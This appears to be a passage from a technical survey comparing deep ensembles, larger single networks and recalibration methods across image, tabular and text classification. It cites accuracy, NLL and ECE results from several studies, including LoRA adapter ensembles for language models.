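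Log loss also makes individual deep trees look especially bad. A fully grown tree often gives some classes a probability of zero, which would make its NLL infinite whenever one of those classes is the right one, so Abe and colleagues added a tiny constant to every probability. Suppose the constant is $10^{-10}$ and 70 of 100 trees are certain of the right class while the other 30 are certain of a wrong one. Each of the 30 has a loss of about 23, and the average over all the trees is 6.9. The forest gives the right class a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.36. Networks that give the true class a reasonable probability most of the time cannot have a Jensen gap that large.

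Like trees, neural networks in an ensemble become more diverse as they grow, but only up to a certain size. Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of ResNets with between one-sixteenth and four times the usual number of channels on CIFAR-10, and varied the depth in a second series. The ensembles kept improving as their members grew. At first the members also became more diverse, but beyond a certain size they became less diverse, and all further improvement came from better individual performance.

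A simpler type of classifier applies logistic regression to randomly generated features of the digits, and the number of features sets its size. As these classifiers grew, diversity rose until the members were just large enough to fit all their training data, then fell. Earlier theoretical work suggests that this happens because making a model larger beyond this point reduces its variance. The extra size then removes some of the variance that averaging would otherwise remove. Abe and colleagues expect the same explanation to hold for the ResNets, but regularisation during training kept them from locating the exact point.

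### Limits of the pool study

The networks in the pool differ in design, size and training, and nobody varied their diversity while keeping the rest fixed. The study is good evidence about which existing networks to pick, but it can't be used to predict how retraining one member with a different objective would affect an ensemble, because a network's objective may be correlated with its size, its age or how carefully its makers tuned it.

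The study built each mixed ensemble from four networks in the same performance band, so it never added a weak network to strong ones. It also used networks trained for the same labelled task, whereas Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found the largest gains when they paired networks with others pretrained on different data. On ImageNet, the study compared mixed ensembles with only three uniform ones. The 1,477 mixed ensembles reuse the same 304 networks, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,477 ensembles with no shared networks would.

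The pool study doesn't hold computation equal either. Strong networks are often larger, so four of them may need far more computation than four weak ones. When computation is fixed, the relevant choice may be between four small networks and one large one.

### One larger network

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble offers anything that an equally good single network doesn't. They compared the averaged predictions of four ResNet-18s with those of one wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built with the original collection procedure.

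They then measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18 for each image. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured from the same baseline, so they also compared pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks with similar performance. The ensemble and the wider network were about as similar to each other as the members of these pairs, so averaging and extra size seem to help on largely the same images.

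A second comparison, between an ensemble of VGG-11 networks and the same wider network, gave a similar result, though the accuracies were less closely matched. The ensemble reached 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and 67.9% on CINIC-10, while the single network reached 94.3% and 68.8%.

Abe and colleagues next tested the belief that ensembles handle distribution shift unusually well. For single networks, performance on familiar data closely predicts performance on shifted data. An ensemble would have a special advantage only if it did better on shifted data than its score on familiar data predicts. On ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newer version of the test set, a single straight line accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy, NLL and Brier score across 93 results for single networks and 274 for ensembles. The ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks, including ensembles that combined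 different designs.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. A network's ECE on familiar data is a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted data, so the researchers switched to a related measure that squares the error in each bin. On ImageNet, the line fitted to that measure explained only 11% of the variation. Ensembles and single networks overlapped, but the scatter was large enough to hide a moderate difference. On CIFAR-10.1, but not on the other two shifted datasets, the ensembles' ECE was somewhat better than their results on familiar images would suggest.

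These comparisons hold performance equal, but not parameters, training compute or compute per prediction. Averaging four networks multiplies all three by about four. So does doubling the width of a single convolutional network, because most of its layers connect every input channel to every output channel. Abe and colleagues accept that a fixed limit on parameters or compute may determine the choice in practice. They also note that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, while an ensemble's members can train in parallel because none depends on the others.

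A single larger network can't always match an ensemble. In the language-model example at the start, where the amount of training text was fixed, an ensemble of three models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The image experiments compared particular pairs of networks that happened to perform equally well, so they don't contradict this.

### Disagreement on unfamiliar data

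One argument for ensembles is that their members should disagree more on unfamiliar inputs and so provide a warning that a single network can't. Abe and colleagues tested this on 13 ensembles of five networks, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when the network is certain. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

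$$1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Bigl(1 - \sum_k \bigl(p_k^{(m)}\bigr)^2\Bigr) \;+\; \text{disagreement}$$

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. If one member gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives each 0.5, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction of 0.7 and 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.42, and the difference of 0.08 is the disagreement. Averaging the predictions also lowers the Brier score by 0.08 relative to the members' average score.

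The members disagreed more on shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure individually, the disagreement was nearly the same. The difference was usually only a few per cent or not statistically significant. Some heavily corrupted images were exceptions, though not consistently across networks. The members therefore disagreed more on shifted images mainly because each was unsure more often, which a single network's confidence can also show.

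The researchers also tested a Gaussian process, a statistical model that combines many possible predictions and can calculate its uncertainty exactly, on a small invented dataset. Unlike disagreement in the ensembles, its equivalent measure rose far from the training data, even when the level of ordinary noise was the same. The networks in each of the 13 ensembles shared a design and a training procedure, so disagreement between networks with different objectives might give a more useful warning.

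### Each method at its best temperature

Recalibration can also improve a single network's predictions without further training. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that researchers should compare the log losses of different methods only after giving each method its own best temperature. A network's temperature after training is partly accidental. If a comparison doesn't correct for this, it can credit an ensemble with an improvement that adjusting the single network's temperature would also have provided, or hide a real one.

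Their clearest example uses random crops and flips at test time, so that each ensemble member sees a different altered copy of the image. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy but worsened the unscaled NLL, so it seemed to harm the probabilities. After temperature scaling, it lowered the NLL of a ten-member ensemble from 0.805 to 0.793 but raised that of a five-member ensemble from 0.823 to 0.855.

To avoid setting aside training images, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on one half and measured the loss on the other. They swapped the halves, repeated the procedure with five random splits, and averaged the results. The next table compares single networks with deep ensembles of ten networks, all at their best temperatures.

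| | Accuracy: single → ten | NLL: single → ten | Reduction in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 94.2% → 95.4% | 0.223 → 0.148 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 95.3% → 96.4% | 0.150 → 0.112 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 95.5% → 96.5% | 0.144 → 0.107 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28 | 96.3% → 97.0% | 0.125 → 0.095 | 24% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 74.6% → 79.2% | 1.087 → 0.794 | 27% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1% → 79.1% | 0.938 → 0.805 | 14% |

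The ensembles keep a clear advantage. On ImageNet, an ensemble of five networks achieves most of this advantage, with an NLL of 0.823. Going from ten networks to fifty lowers the NLL only from 0.805 to 0.788.

In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 results without mixup, the ensemble's NLL was 0.388 lower than the single network's before scaling. With both scaled, it was 0.300 lower, so a little over three-quarters of the advantage remained. The ensemble's advantage in ECE disappeared.

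Substitutes for a deep ensemble that need less computation did much worse than the ensemble in a study by Ashukha and colleagues. They scored each substitute by how many separately trained networks would have to be averaged to give the same scaled NLL. On CIFAR-10, a hundred passes of Monte Carlo dropout through a Wide ResNet matched 1.4 networks. On ImageNet, fifty samples from variational inference, which learns a spread of values for every weight, matched 1.2. Most of the apparent advantage of such methods over a single network on CIFAR-10 vanished once the single network had a good temperature.

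Averaging over altered copies of the image was a stronger alternative. One ResNet-50 that averaged its predictions over fifty random crops and flips of each ImageNet picture had a scaled NLL of 0.805, the same as ten networks each run once per picture. Its accuracy was 78.9%, against 79.1% for the ten networks. The single network needs five times as many passes per prediction but only a tenth of the training.

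As in other tests of deep ensembles, the members were as good as the single network, so the results don't show how weak a member can be before it stops helping. A test of whether an ensemble of weaker members at least matches the single network should use the single network's loss after temperature scaling, which is harder to beat than its unscaled loss.

### What recalibration can't fix

Much of the ensemble's advantage survives recalibration for a mathematical reason. In *CalArena*, a large benchmark of recalibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) divide a proper score into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain with perfect calibration. Recalibration can lower calibration error but never refinement error, because it uses only the predictions the network has already made.

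Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 for two photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog. Any recalibration must give both photographs the same new probability. The best choice is 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693. Suppose a second network gives "cat" 0.8 for the first photograph and 0.2 for the second. Averaging the two networks' predictions gives 0.75 and 0.45, for an average loss of 0.443. The second network could be worse than the first on most other photographs and still provide information here that no recalibration of the first could recover.

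Some recalibration methods work better than temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one dataset with one trained model, and ranked methods by how often they beat one another on Brier score. On 20 image tasks with more than two classes, the best method, structured matrix scaling, beat close to 95% of its competitors on average, while no recalibration beat fewer than 20%. Structured matrix scaling adjusts each class's log-probability using those of all the other classes. For ten classes, it fits 110 parameters, compared with one for temperature scaling, and uses penalties to prevent overfitting. Without suitable penalties, methods with the same number of parameters hardly improved on temperature scaling.

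So the advantages in the table above may be somewhat too large, since a better recalibration method might help a single network more than it helps an ensemble. *CalArena* doesn't show whether this happens, because Berta and colleagues didn't compare recalibrated networks with recalibrated averages of networks. They also excluded ensembles when they picked models from a leading benchmark for tabular data. Their methods need only a model's probabilities, so someone could easily apply them to an average.

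Recalibration also helps much less on some kinds of data. In 832 experiments with older types of model on two-class tabular data, the best recalibration methods beat about 60% of their competitors, while the model without recalibration beat about 50%. Methods that sort predictions into bins worsened the Brier score in these experiments, although they scored well on ECE across the benchmark.

### Six similar models for tabular data

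*Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles against a strong single model on 153 classification tasks. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. None of the six models was best on every task. On about a quarter of the tasks, the best model was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the worst, which seems a good reason to combine them.

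The researchers tried six ways of combining the models. Greedy selection repeatedly adds whichever model most improves accuracy on validation data, and may add the same model many times. Stacking trains a logistic regression on the models' predictions. The cascade feeds those predictions and the original input data into a second round of models, then applies greedy selection. The results table omits the sixth method, which ran each model with three random seeds. NLL rank is a method's average position among 12 methods, where lower is better. ECE covers only some of the tasks.

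| | Accuracy | NLL | NLL rank | ECE | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (TabICLv2) | 88.1% | 0.274 | 4.1 | 2.4% | 0.7 |
| Weighted average | 87.9% | 0.282 | 5.5 | 2.8% | 6.6 |
| Each model temperature-scaled, then averaged | 87.9% | 0.283 | 6.5 | 2.7% | 6.6 |
| Greedy selection | 88.1% | 0.278 | 4.5 | 2.5% | 6.7 |
| Stacking | 88.0% | 0.288 | 8.1 | 2.7% | 6.6 |
| Cascade | 88.2% | 0.289 | 4.6 | 2.6% | 178.5 |

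None of the ensembles had a lower average NLL than the best single model. Only the cascade was significantly more accurate, by 0.18 percentage points, and it took about 250 times as long.

The break-even condition explains the result for the weighted average. The six models' NLLs average 0.296, which is 0.022 above the best model's. Since the weights were nearly equal, the Jensen gap was about 0.296 − 0.282 = 0.014, too small to make up the difference. (TabICLv2 has a slight unfair advantage as a rival, because it earned the title of best model on these same tasks. Someone choosing a model in advance might have picked a worse one.)

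Tanna and colleagues blame the small gains on how similar the models are. For each pair they counted the rows that both models got right ($a$), that only one or only the other got right ($b$ and $c$), and that both got wrong ($d$), and calculated

$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc}$$

$Q$ is 0 if the two models err independently and 1 if one model makes mistakes only where the other does. $Q$ averaged 0.961. They also proved that an ensemble's accuracy can't differ from a member's by more than the share of rows on which the members disagree, since averaging never overturns a unanimous choice.

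That ceiling exists but can be quite high. Suppose two models are each 88% accurate on 100 rows, with 84 rows that both get right, 8 that both get wrong, and 4 that each gets right alone. $Q$ is 0.95, yet always choosing the correct model when they disagree would give 92% accuracy. So a high $Q$ doesn't by itself limit the gain to a fraction of a point. The combination methods also failed to identify the correct model when the models disagreed.

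Stacking shows why a combination shouldn't be judged by accuracy alone. It was about as accurate as the best single model but had the worst NLL rank of all the ensembles, although the calibration measures barely show this harm. Tanna and colleagues think the logistic regression makes the probabilities too sharp, but they don't measure this separately, and overfitting on the smaller tables could have a similar effect. They also conclude that stacking has the worst calibration of the six ensembles. Their ECE figures don't support this, because the weighted average, the scaled average and the three-seed ensemble all have slightly higher ECEs.

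Scaling each model before averaging didn't help either. Compared with a plain weighted average, it left the ECE about the same and worsened the NLL rank, which is consistent with the earlier image results. Tanna and colleagues didn't try recalibrating the ensemble's own output, which they list as an open question.

As with the image pool, this study observes six finished models, so it can't isolate why they fail on the same rows. Their shared style of pretraining is a plausible reason, but some rows may be hard for any model. Several of the models may also have seen some of the test tables during pretraining, which would make the measured gains less reliable. The study didn't include a very different kind of model, such as gradient-boosted decision trees. Adding one would test the pretraining explanation more directly by showing whether the shared mistakes and the small gains both change.

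## Text classification experiments

Images account for most of the evidence so far. To see whether text behaves the same way, it helps to have one study that treats both alike. Fredsgaard and Schmidt ran the same experiments on four kinds of data:

- AG News, 120,000 training articles in four topics, with ensembles of eight BiLSTMs (small networks that process a text in both directions);
- CIFAR-10, with ensembles of four Wide ResNets;
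- NCI1, a collection of 4,110 graphs in two classes, with ensembles of four graph networks;
- Covertype, 581,012 table rows about forest cover, with ensembles of eight plain networks.

### Tuning for the ensemble's loss

Practitioners usually pick the training settings that work best for one network and then train every member with them. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared this with picking the settings that work best for the ensemble. The two choices can differ because tuning a single network ignores the Jensen gap. Suppose one setting gives an average loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.05, and another gives 0.33 and 0.10. Tuning a single network would favor the first setting, but the second gives a lower ensemble loss, 0.23 instead of 0.25.

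The difference was clearest for early stopping, which here ended training once the validation loss had not improved for ten passes through the training data. Individual stopping uses each member's own NLL as that loss, while joint stopping uses the ensemble's. Under joint stopping, the members trained for longer, past the points where their own validation NLL was lowest. They made fewer mistakes on average, but their NLL and calibration generally got worse. The ensembles still had lower error and NLL on all four kinds of data, as Sollich and Krogh's theory of overfitted members predicts. Their ECE improved on text, images and tables and stayed about the same on graphs.

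If the members' average NLL rises while the ensemble's falls, the difference between them, called the Jensen gap, must have grown. But the study's diversity measure, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy, rose only on text. It fell on tabular data and hardly changed on images and graphs. This measure doesn't depend on which class is true, so it can fail to reflect the disagreement that lowers the loss.

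Joint stopping needs validation data that no member has trained on, which leaves less data for training. Giving each member a separate validation set avoids this problem but makes it impossible to test the whole ensemble, and it gave the worst results. As a compromise, Fredsgaard and Schmidt let each member share half of its validation set with one neighbour and half with another, so they could at least test pairs. This helped mainly on graphs and tables, when the validation sets were large.

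Separate validation sets are riskier when members share weights, because one member's validation images are another's training images. In BatchEnsembles on CIFAR-10, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found signs of this leakage when the members started out nearly identical. Starting each member's own multipliers at random values of +1 or −1 prevented it. With a common validation set, this initialization also raised disagreement from 0.007 to 0.106 and lowered the NLL from 0.440 to 0.258, compared with 0.221 for a deep ensemble. Whether BatchEnsemble members end up nearly identical, as they did in earlier experiments, can therefore depend on how training starts.

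Joint tuning mattered less for weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls a network's weights towards zero. Joint tuning gave slightly weaker decay on images, graphs and tables. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the ensemble's ECE from 0.9% to 0.6% and its NLL from 0.129 to 0.127, and barely changed its accuracy. On AG News both methods gave the same value.

### Weak members on text and images

Fredsgaard and Schmidt also trained ensembles with no weight decay, mainly to see how robust they were. This is also a direct test of weaker members against a well-tuned single network. Each table cell gives accuracy, NLL and ECE.

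| | Average member, no decay | Ensemble, no decay | Single network, tuned decay | Ensemble, tuned decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 87.9% / 1.085 / 10.3% | 92.2% / 0.328 / 2.9% | 90.0% / 0.341 / 4.5% | 92.5% / 0.232 / 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% / 0.447 / 5.8% | 93.4% / 0.247 / 1.8% | 95.1% / 0.160 / 1.2% | 95.9% / 0.129 / 0.9% |
| NCI1 | 81.0% / 1.072 / 14.3% | 81.9% / 0.741 / 10.5% | 79.9% / 0.480 / 4.2% | 80.8% / 0.443 / 3.4% |
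| Covertype | 96.8% / 0.092 / 0.7% | 96.9% / 0.082 / 0.4% | 96.6% / 0.088 / 0.3% | 96.7% / 0.084 / 0.1% |

On AG News, the weak members had about three times the NLL of the tuned network, but their averaged predictions had better accuracy, NLL and ECE than the tuned network's. The break-even condition was barely met, since the Jensen gap was 0.757 and the members' deficit was 0.744. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.200 and the deficit was 0.287, and the tuned network did better on all three measures.

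The AG News ensemble had eight members and the CIFAR-10 ensemble only four, and the networks were of quite different kinds, so comparing them doesn't show that text suits weak members better than images do. There was also no reason to prefer the weak members on AG News, because eight tuned members had an NLL of 0.232. On graphs, the ensemble without decay was more accurate than the tuned network but had a much worse NLL and ECE.

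### Temperature scaling on text and images

The single network on AG News was overconfident, so temperature scaling can make it a stronger baseline. Fredsgaard and Schmidt held out 5% of the training data to fit temperatures, and the next table gives the resulting NLL and ECE.

| | AG News, average member | AG News, ensemble | CIFAR-10, average member | CIFAR-10, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.322 / 3.8% | 0.235 / 2.1% | 0.161 / 1.2% | 0.134 / 0.9% |
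| Each member scaled separately | 0.289 / 1.6% | 0.242 / 4.2% | 0.161 / 0.9% | 0.136 / 1.3% |
| One temperature fitted to the ensemble | 0.314 / 3.5% | 0.234 / 2.1% | 0.167 / 1.7% | 0.133 / 0.5% |

On AG News, a temperature-scaled single network has a lower NLL (0.289 vs. 0.328) and ECE (1.6% vs. 2.9%) than the ensemble of weak members above, but the ensemble is still about two points more accurate. Fredsgaard and Schmidt didn't temperature-scale that ensemble, so there is no fair comparison of NLL.

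Temperature scaling each member separately improved the members' calibration but doubled the AG News ensemble's ECE, because averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident, as theory predicts. Fitting one temperature to the ensemble left its ECE on AG News unchanged, although the paper's text describes an improvement. Averaging had already removed most of the members' overconfidence, so there was little left to correct. On the graphs, where 5% is only about 160 examples, fitting one temperature raised the ensemble's ECE from 2.8% to 3.9%.

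The well-tuned ensemble keeps most of its advantage over the single network when each uses its own best temperature. On AG News, its lead in NLL shrinks from 0.087 to 0.055, and its lead in ECE disappears. Rahaman and Thiery's networks on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

### Changed losses and ensembles of RoBERTa

Most text classifiers are now pretrained language models fine-tuned, or trained further, on the labelled task. Since the networks in an ensemble all start from the same pretrained weights, they may end up more alike than networks trained from scratch.

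In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer language model, on three tasks: sorting questions into six types (TREC), sentences from film reviews into positive and negative (SST2), and articles into 20 topics (20 Newsgroups). Their ensembles had at most five members, which started out identical except for a randomly initialised layer near the output.

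They also changed the training loss. The most successful version replaced cross-entropy with the Brier score and added a small reward for uncertain predictions:

$$\sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2 + \beta \sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $\beta$ is 0.001. With all the training data, this loss gave a single model a lower NLL than an ordinary ensemble on every task. On 20 Newsgroups, for example, the NLL was 0.580 for the single model and 0.623 for the ensemble. With only 10% of the data, the changed loss lowered accuracy on all three tasks, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and the ordinary ensemble had the lower NLL each time.

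The table shows Kim and colleagues' results from combining the changed loss with mixup and then with an ensemble. Each cell gives accuracy, NLL and ECE.

| | Ordinary loss, single | Ordinary loss, ensemble | Changed loss and mixup, single | Changed loss and mixup, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 10% of data | 94.0% / 0.249 / 4.1% | 95.0% / 0.190 / 2.9% | 94.8% / 0.220 / 2.2% | 94.9% / 0.188 / 3.2% |
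| SST2, 10% | 91.2% / 0.431 / 7.4% | 91.4% / 0.295 / 4.9% | 90.9% / 0.266 / 4.5% | 91.8% / 0.222 / 2.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 10% | 76.6% / 0.904 / 11.4% | 78.1% / 0.790 / 7.5% | 76.3% / 0.842 / 6.4% | 78.1% / 0.749 / 2.0% |
| TREC, all data | 97.4% / 0.152 / 2.4% | 97.3% / 0.128 / 2.1% | 97.3% / 0.122 / 2.0% | 97.4% / 0.115 / 2.8% |
| SST2, all data | 94.4% / 0.264 / 4.1% | 94.6% / 0.192 / 3.1% | 94.8% / 0.163 / 2.1% | 95.3% / 0.142 / 1.6% |
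| 20 Newsgroups, all data | 86.0% / 0.683 / 9.5% | 86.8% / 0.623 / 7.9% | 86.1% / 0.563 / 5.1% | 86.7% / 0.532 / 3.7% |

The combination had the lowest NLL in all six rows. It also had the lowest ECE on SST2 and 20 Newsgroups. On TREC, averaging the models with the changed loss raised their ECE, from 2.2% to 3.2% and from 2.0% to 2.8%. The likely reason is underconfidence, as with mixup on images, though the paper doesn't report whether the combined predictions were too cautious or too bold. TREC also has only 500 test questions, which makes its ECE noisy. (The single-model figures for TREC with 10% of the data are identical to those the paper gives for mixup alone, so one entry may be a copying error.)

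Kim and colleagues didn't temperature-scale any of these models. In the image experiments, fitting a temperature gave most of the benefit of changing the loss, and the same could be true for RoBERTa.

### Do regularised losses remove useful disagreement?

A loss that discourages confidence might make an ensemble's members more alike, which would reduce the benefit of combining them. Kim and colleagues measured how often members predicted different classes. Members of ordinary ensembles disagreed often when trained on 10% of the data, but when trained on all of it, they disagreed less than members of ensembles with mixup or the changed loss on every task. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Models that fit the same training data too closely end up making the same predictions, and both mixup and the changed loss slow this down.

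Averaging still lowered NLL less for models trained with the changed loss and mixup than for ordinary models. With all the data, it lowered the NLL of ordinary models by 0.024 on TREC, 0.072 on SST2 and 0.060 on 20 Newsgroups, and that of the other models by 0.008, 0.021 and 0.031. With 10% of the data, the reduction was also smaller for the other models on all three tasks.

Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of disagreement. In a two-class task, two members that give the true class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 choose different classes, but their Jensen gap is 0.02. Two members that give it 0.45 and 0.001 both choose the wrong class, and their gap is 2.36. Regularised losses make very confident mistakes rarer, which removes the kind of disagreement that lets averaging reduce log loss most. This isn't a reason to avoid regularised losses, since the members improved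 by more than the ensemble lost in diversity.

The accuracy results are more mixed. Ensembling helped the regularised models more than the ordinary ones in four of the six rows and less in the other two.

### Low-rank adapters

RoBERTa is small enough to fine-tune several times. Keeping five full copies of a modern language model is much harder, so researchers now often build ensembles from low-rank adapters, or LoRA. An adapter leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

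$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, built ensembles of LoRA adapters for the 13-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA. The full model takes 25 GB of storage, and one adapter takes 30 MB. Each member has its own adapter matrices $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, all members begin as the same model, and only their random $A$ matrices and the order of the training examples can make them differ.

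On six sets of multiple-choice questions, averaging five adapters usually improved both accuracy and ECE. Wang and colleagues also regularised the adapters with weight decay of 100 to 1,000 on $B$, instead of the usual 0.01. This usually made members less accurate but better calibrated, and averaging still helped. Of the adapter studies, this comes closest to examining the trade-off between members' individual accuracy and their diversity, but every member of an ensemble had the same regularisation, and stronger regularisation is more likely to make members similar than different.

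More recent work compares such ensembles with methods that get several predictions from one adapter. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) split an adapter into its eight simplest components, learn a probability of switching each one on, and average ten predictions, randomly switching the components on or off for each. The table averages their results for Llama-3.1-8B over six tasks, and over college chemistry and physics questions given to models trained on an easier set of science questions. Each cell gives accuracy, NLL and ECE.

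| | Six familiar tasks | College chemistry and physics |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 85.1% / 0.73 / 12.1% | 44.1% / 2.08 / 35.4% |
| Ensemble of adapters | 85.8% / 0.56 / 10.2% | 47.0% / 1.45 / 22.9% |
| One adapter, random switches | 85.1% / 0.43 / 4.1% | 48.6% / 1.25 / 15.0% |

The ensemble had a lower NLL and ECE than one ordinary adapter in all ten settings, though it was less accurate in three. It was still very overconfident, and on the college questions its NLL was slightly worse than the 1.39 from giving all four answers equal probability. The adapter with random switches had a lower NLL and ECE than the ensemble in every setting, but was less accurate on five of the six familiar tasks.

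*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) likewise replaced an ordinary adapter with a single probabilistic one. Compared with one ordinary adapter, the probabilistic adapter cut ECE by up to 84% and NLL by up to 76%, and took about 1.2 times the resources to train.

Overconfidence may explain much of the ensembles' worse performance in these results, and fitting a single temperature to the ensemble could reduce it. Zhang and colleagues don't test this. Their results also show that ranking methods by ECE can mislead. An older method, which estimates the uncertainty of an adapter's weights after training, had a lower ECE than the ensemble in eight of the ten settings but a higher NLL in six. *LoRA-Ensemble* reports a similar result for BERT on film reviews, where the older method had a slightly lower ECE than an ensemble of adapters but worse accuracy, NLL and Brier score.

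As with other networks, whether averaging adapters improves calibration depends on how confident the individual adapters are. In the image experiments in *LoRA-Ensemble*, a single adapter on CIFAR-100 was almost calibrated, with an ECE of 1.4%. Averaging sixteen adapters raised the ECE to 3.5%, though it lowered the NLL from 0.671 to 0.587. On photographs of skin lesions, the single adapter was overconfident, and averaging cut the ECE from 8.5% to 3.7%. The language-model adapters are also overconfident, and averaging improves their calibration too.

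### Members that learn from different annotators

The members of each ensemble above all had the same objective. Tasks with subjective labels offer a natural way to vary it. People disagree about whether a post is hateful or abusive, so each member can learn from a different person's labels.

Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, trained ensemble members based on BERT or its Arabic counterpart in two ways. In the first, each text's label comes from a randomly chosen annotator. In the second, each member trains only on the labels from one particular annotator. The aim is to predict the proportion of annotators who choose each label. If three of five call a post offensive, the target is 0.6, and even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.673 on that post.

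After training the members, Cui and colleagues freeze them and learn how many to use and how much weight $w_k$ to give each. They minimise

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{F1}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{CE}} + s\,\lambda_3 \sum_{k,l} w_k w_l \,\bigl\| p^{(k)} - p^{(l)} \bigr\|_1 + \lambda_4 \sum_k w_k^2$$

where $L_{\text{F1}}$ penalises wrong classifications, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy to the annotators' answers, and the third term, averaged over the texts, measures disagreement. Setting $s = -1$ rewards disagreement and $s = +1$ penalises it.

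Because the members are frozen, this reward can only move weight between them, not make them differ more. With two members, the disagreement term is proportional to $2w(1-w)$, which is 0.5 at equal weights and 0.18 at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the reward mostly keeps one member from getting nearly all the weight. It is therefore much safer than the rewards that damaged large image networks, but its effects were inconsistent. On HS-Brexit, a set of posts about Brexit, one version of the loss gave a cross-entropy of 0.662 with the reward and 0.374 with the penalty. Under another version, the reward did better, at 0.347 against 0.449.

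The next table compares the two kinds of members. Each cell gives accuracy against the majority label, cross-entropy, Brier score and distance, which is the total absolute difference between the predicted and actual distributions of answers.

| | Annotators | Random annotators | One annotator per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse (abuse in dialogues) | 8 | 93.3% / 0.215 / 0.064 / 0.185 | 93.0% / 0.299 / 0.073 / 0.155 |
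| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 6 | 89.1% / 0.344 / 0.080 / 0.271 | 89.3% / 0.441 / 0.093 / 0.237 |
| MD-Agreement (offensive posts) | 670 | 81.5% / 0.509 / 0.109 / 0.365 | 78.9% / 0.651 / 0.159 / 0.403 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic posts) | 3 | 75.7% / 0.572 / 0.218 / 0.537 | 73.7% / 0.656 / 0.263 / 0.559 |

Ensembles with each member tied to one annotator came closer to the actual split of annotators' answers on ConvAbuse and HS-Brexit. Cui and colleagues explain that a few people each labelled many texts in these datasets, so a member could learn a stable point of view. MD-Agreement has an average of only about 50 training labels per annotator, too few to learn much from. ArMIS has only three annotators, which limits the ensemble to three members.

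The evidence that annotator-specific members help is weak, though. Their cross-entropy and Brier score were worse on all four datasets. They clearly did better only on distance, which isn't a proper score and can reward overconfidence. For example, if 70% of similar posts get a unanimous "no" and 30% a unanimous "yes", the forecast with the smallest average distance is a certain "no".

The comparison is also complicated by the number of members each method could use. On HS-Brexit and ArMIS, every annotator labelled every text, so the annotator-specific members weren't short of data, but there could be at most six of them on HS-Brexit and three on ArMIS. The other method could use up to ten, and larger ensembles generally had a lower cross-entropy in this study.

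The choice of weights made the most difference where the ensemble members were weakest. On MD-Agreement, replacing equal weights with learned ones lowered the cross-entropy of the annotator-specific ensemble by 0.56 and raised its accuracy by 3.5 points.

Cui and colleagues report results only for whole ensembles, so we can't tell from their figures whether the annotator-specific members disagreed enough to make up for being weaker. Text classification still lacks an experiment that averages models trained with different objectives, such as different pretraining tasks or losses, where some models are clearly worse than the best. It would need to report accuracy, NLL and ECE for each member and for the average, and compare the average with a temperature-scaled copy of the best member.

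## Studies of averaged language model answers and forecasts

Fine-tuned text classifiers in an ensemble usually share a starting point and an objective, but language models from different companies differ in data, size, design and training, and some are much weaker than others. Researchers can ask these models the same question and combine their answers without further training. Such studies provide plenty of evidence about weaker but more diverse members, although it is hard to tell which of these differences made them diverse.

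Some studies use multiple-choice exams, where each model picks an option and the group votes, which tests only accuracy. Others ask each model for the probability that an event will happen, such as 0.7, and average the answers. These averaged forecasts can be scored on NLL, Brier score and calibration error, just like the averaged predictions of several image classifiers.

### Fifteen models and a prediction market

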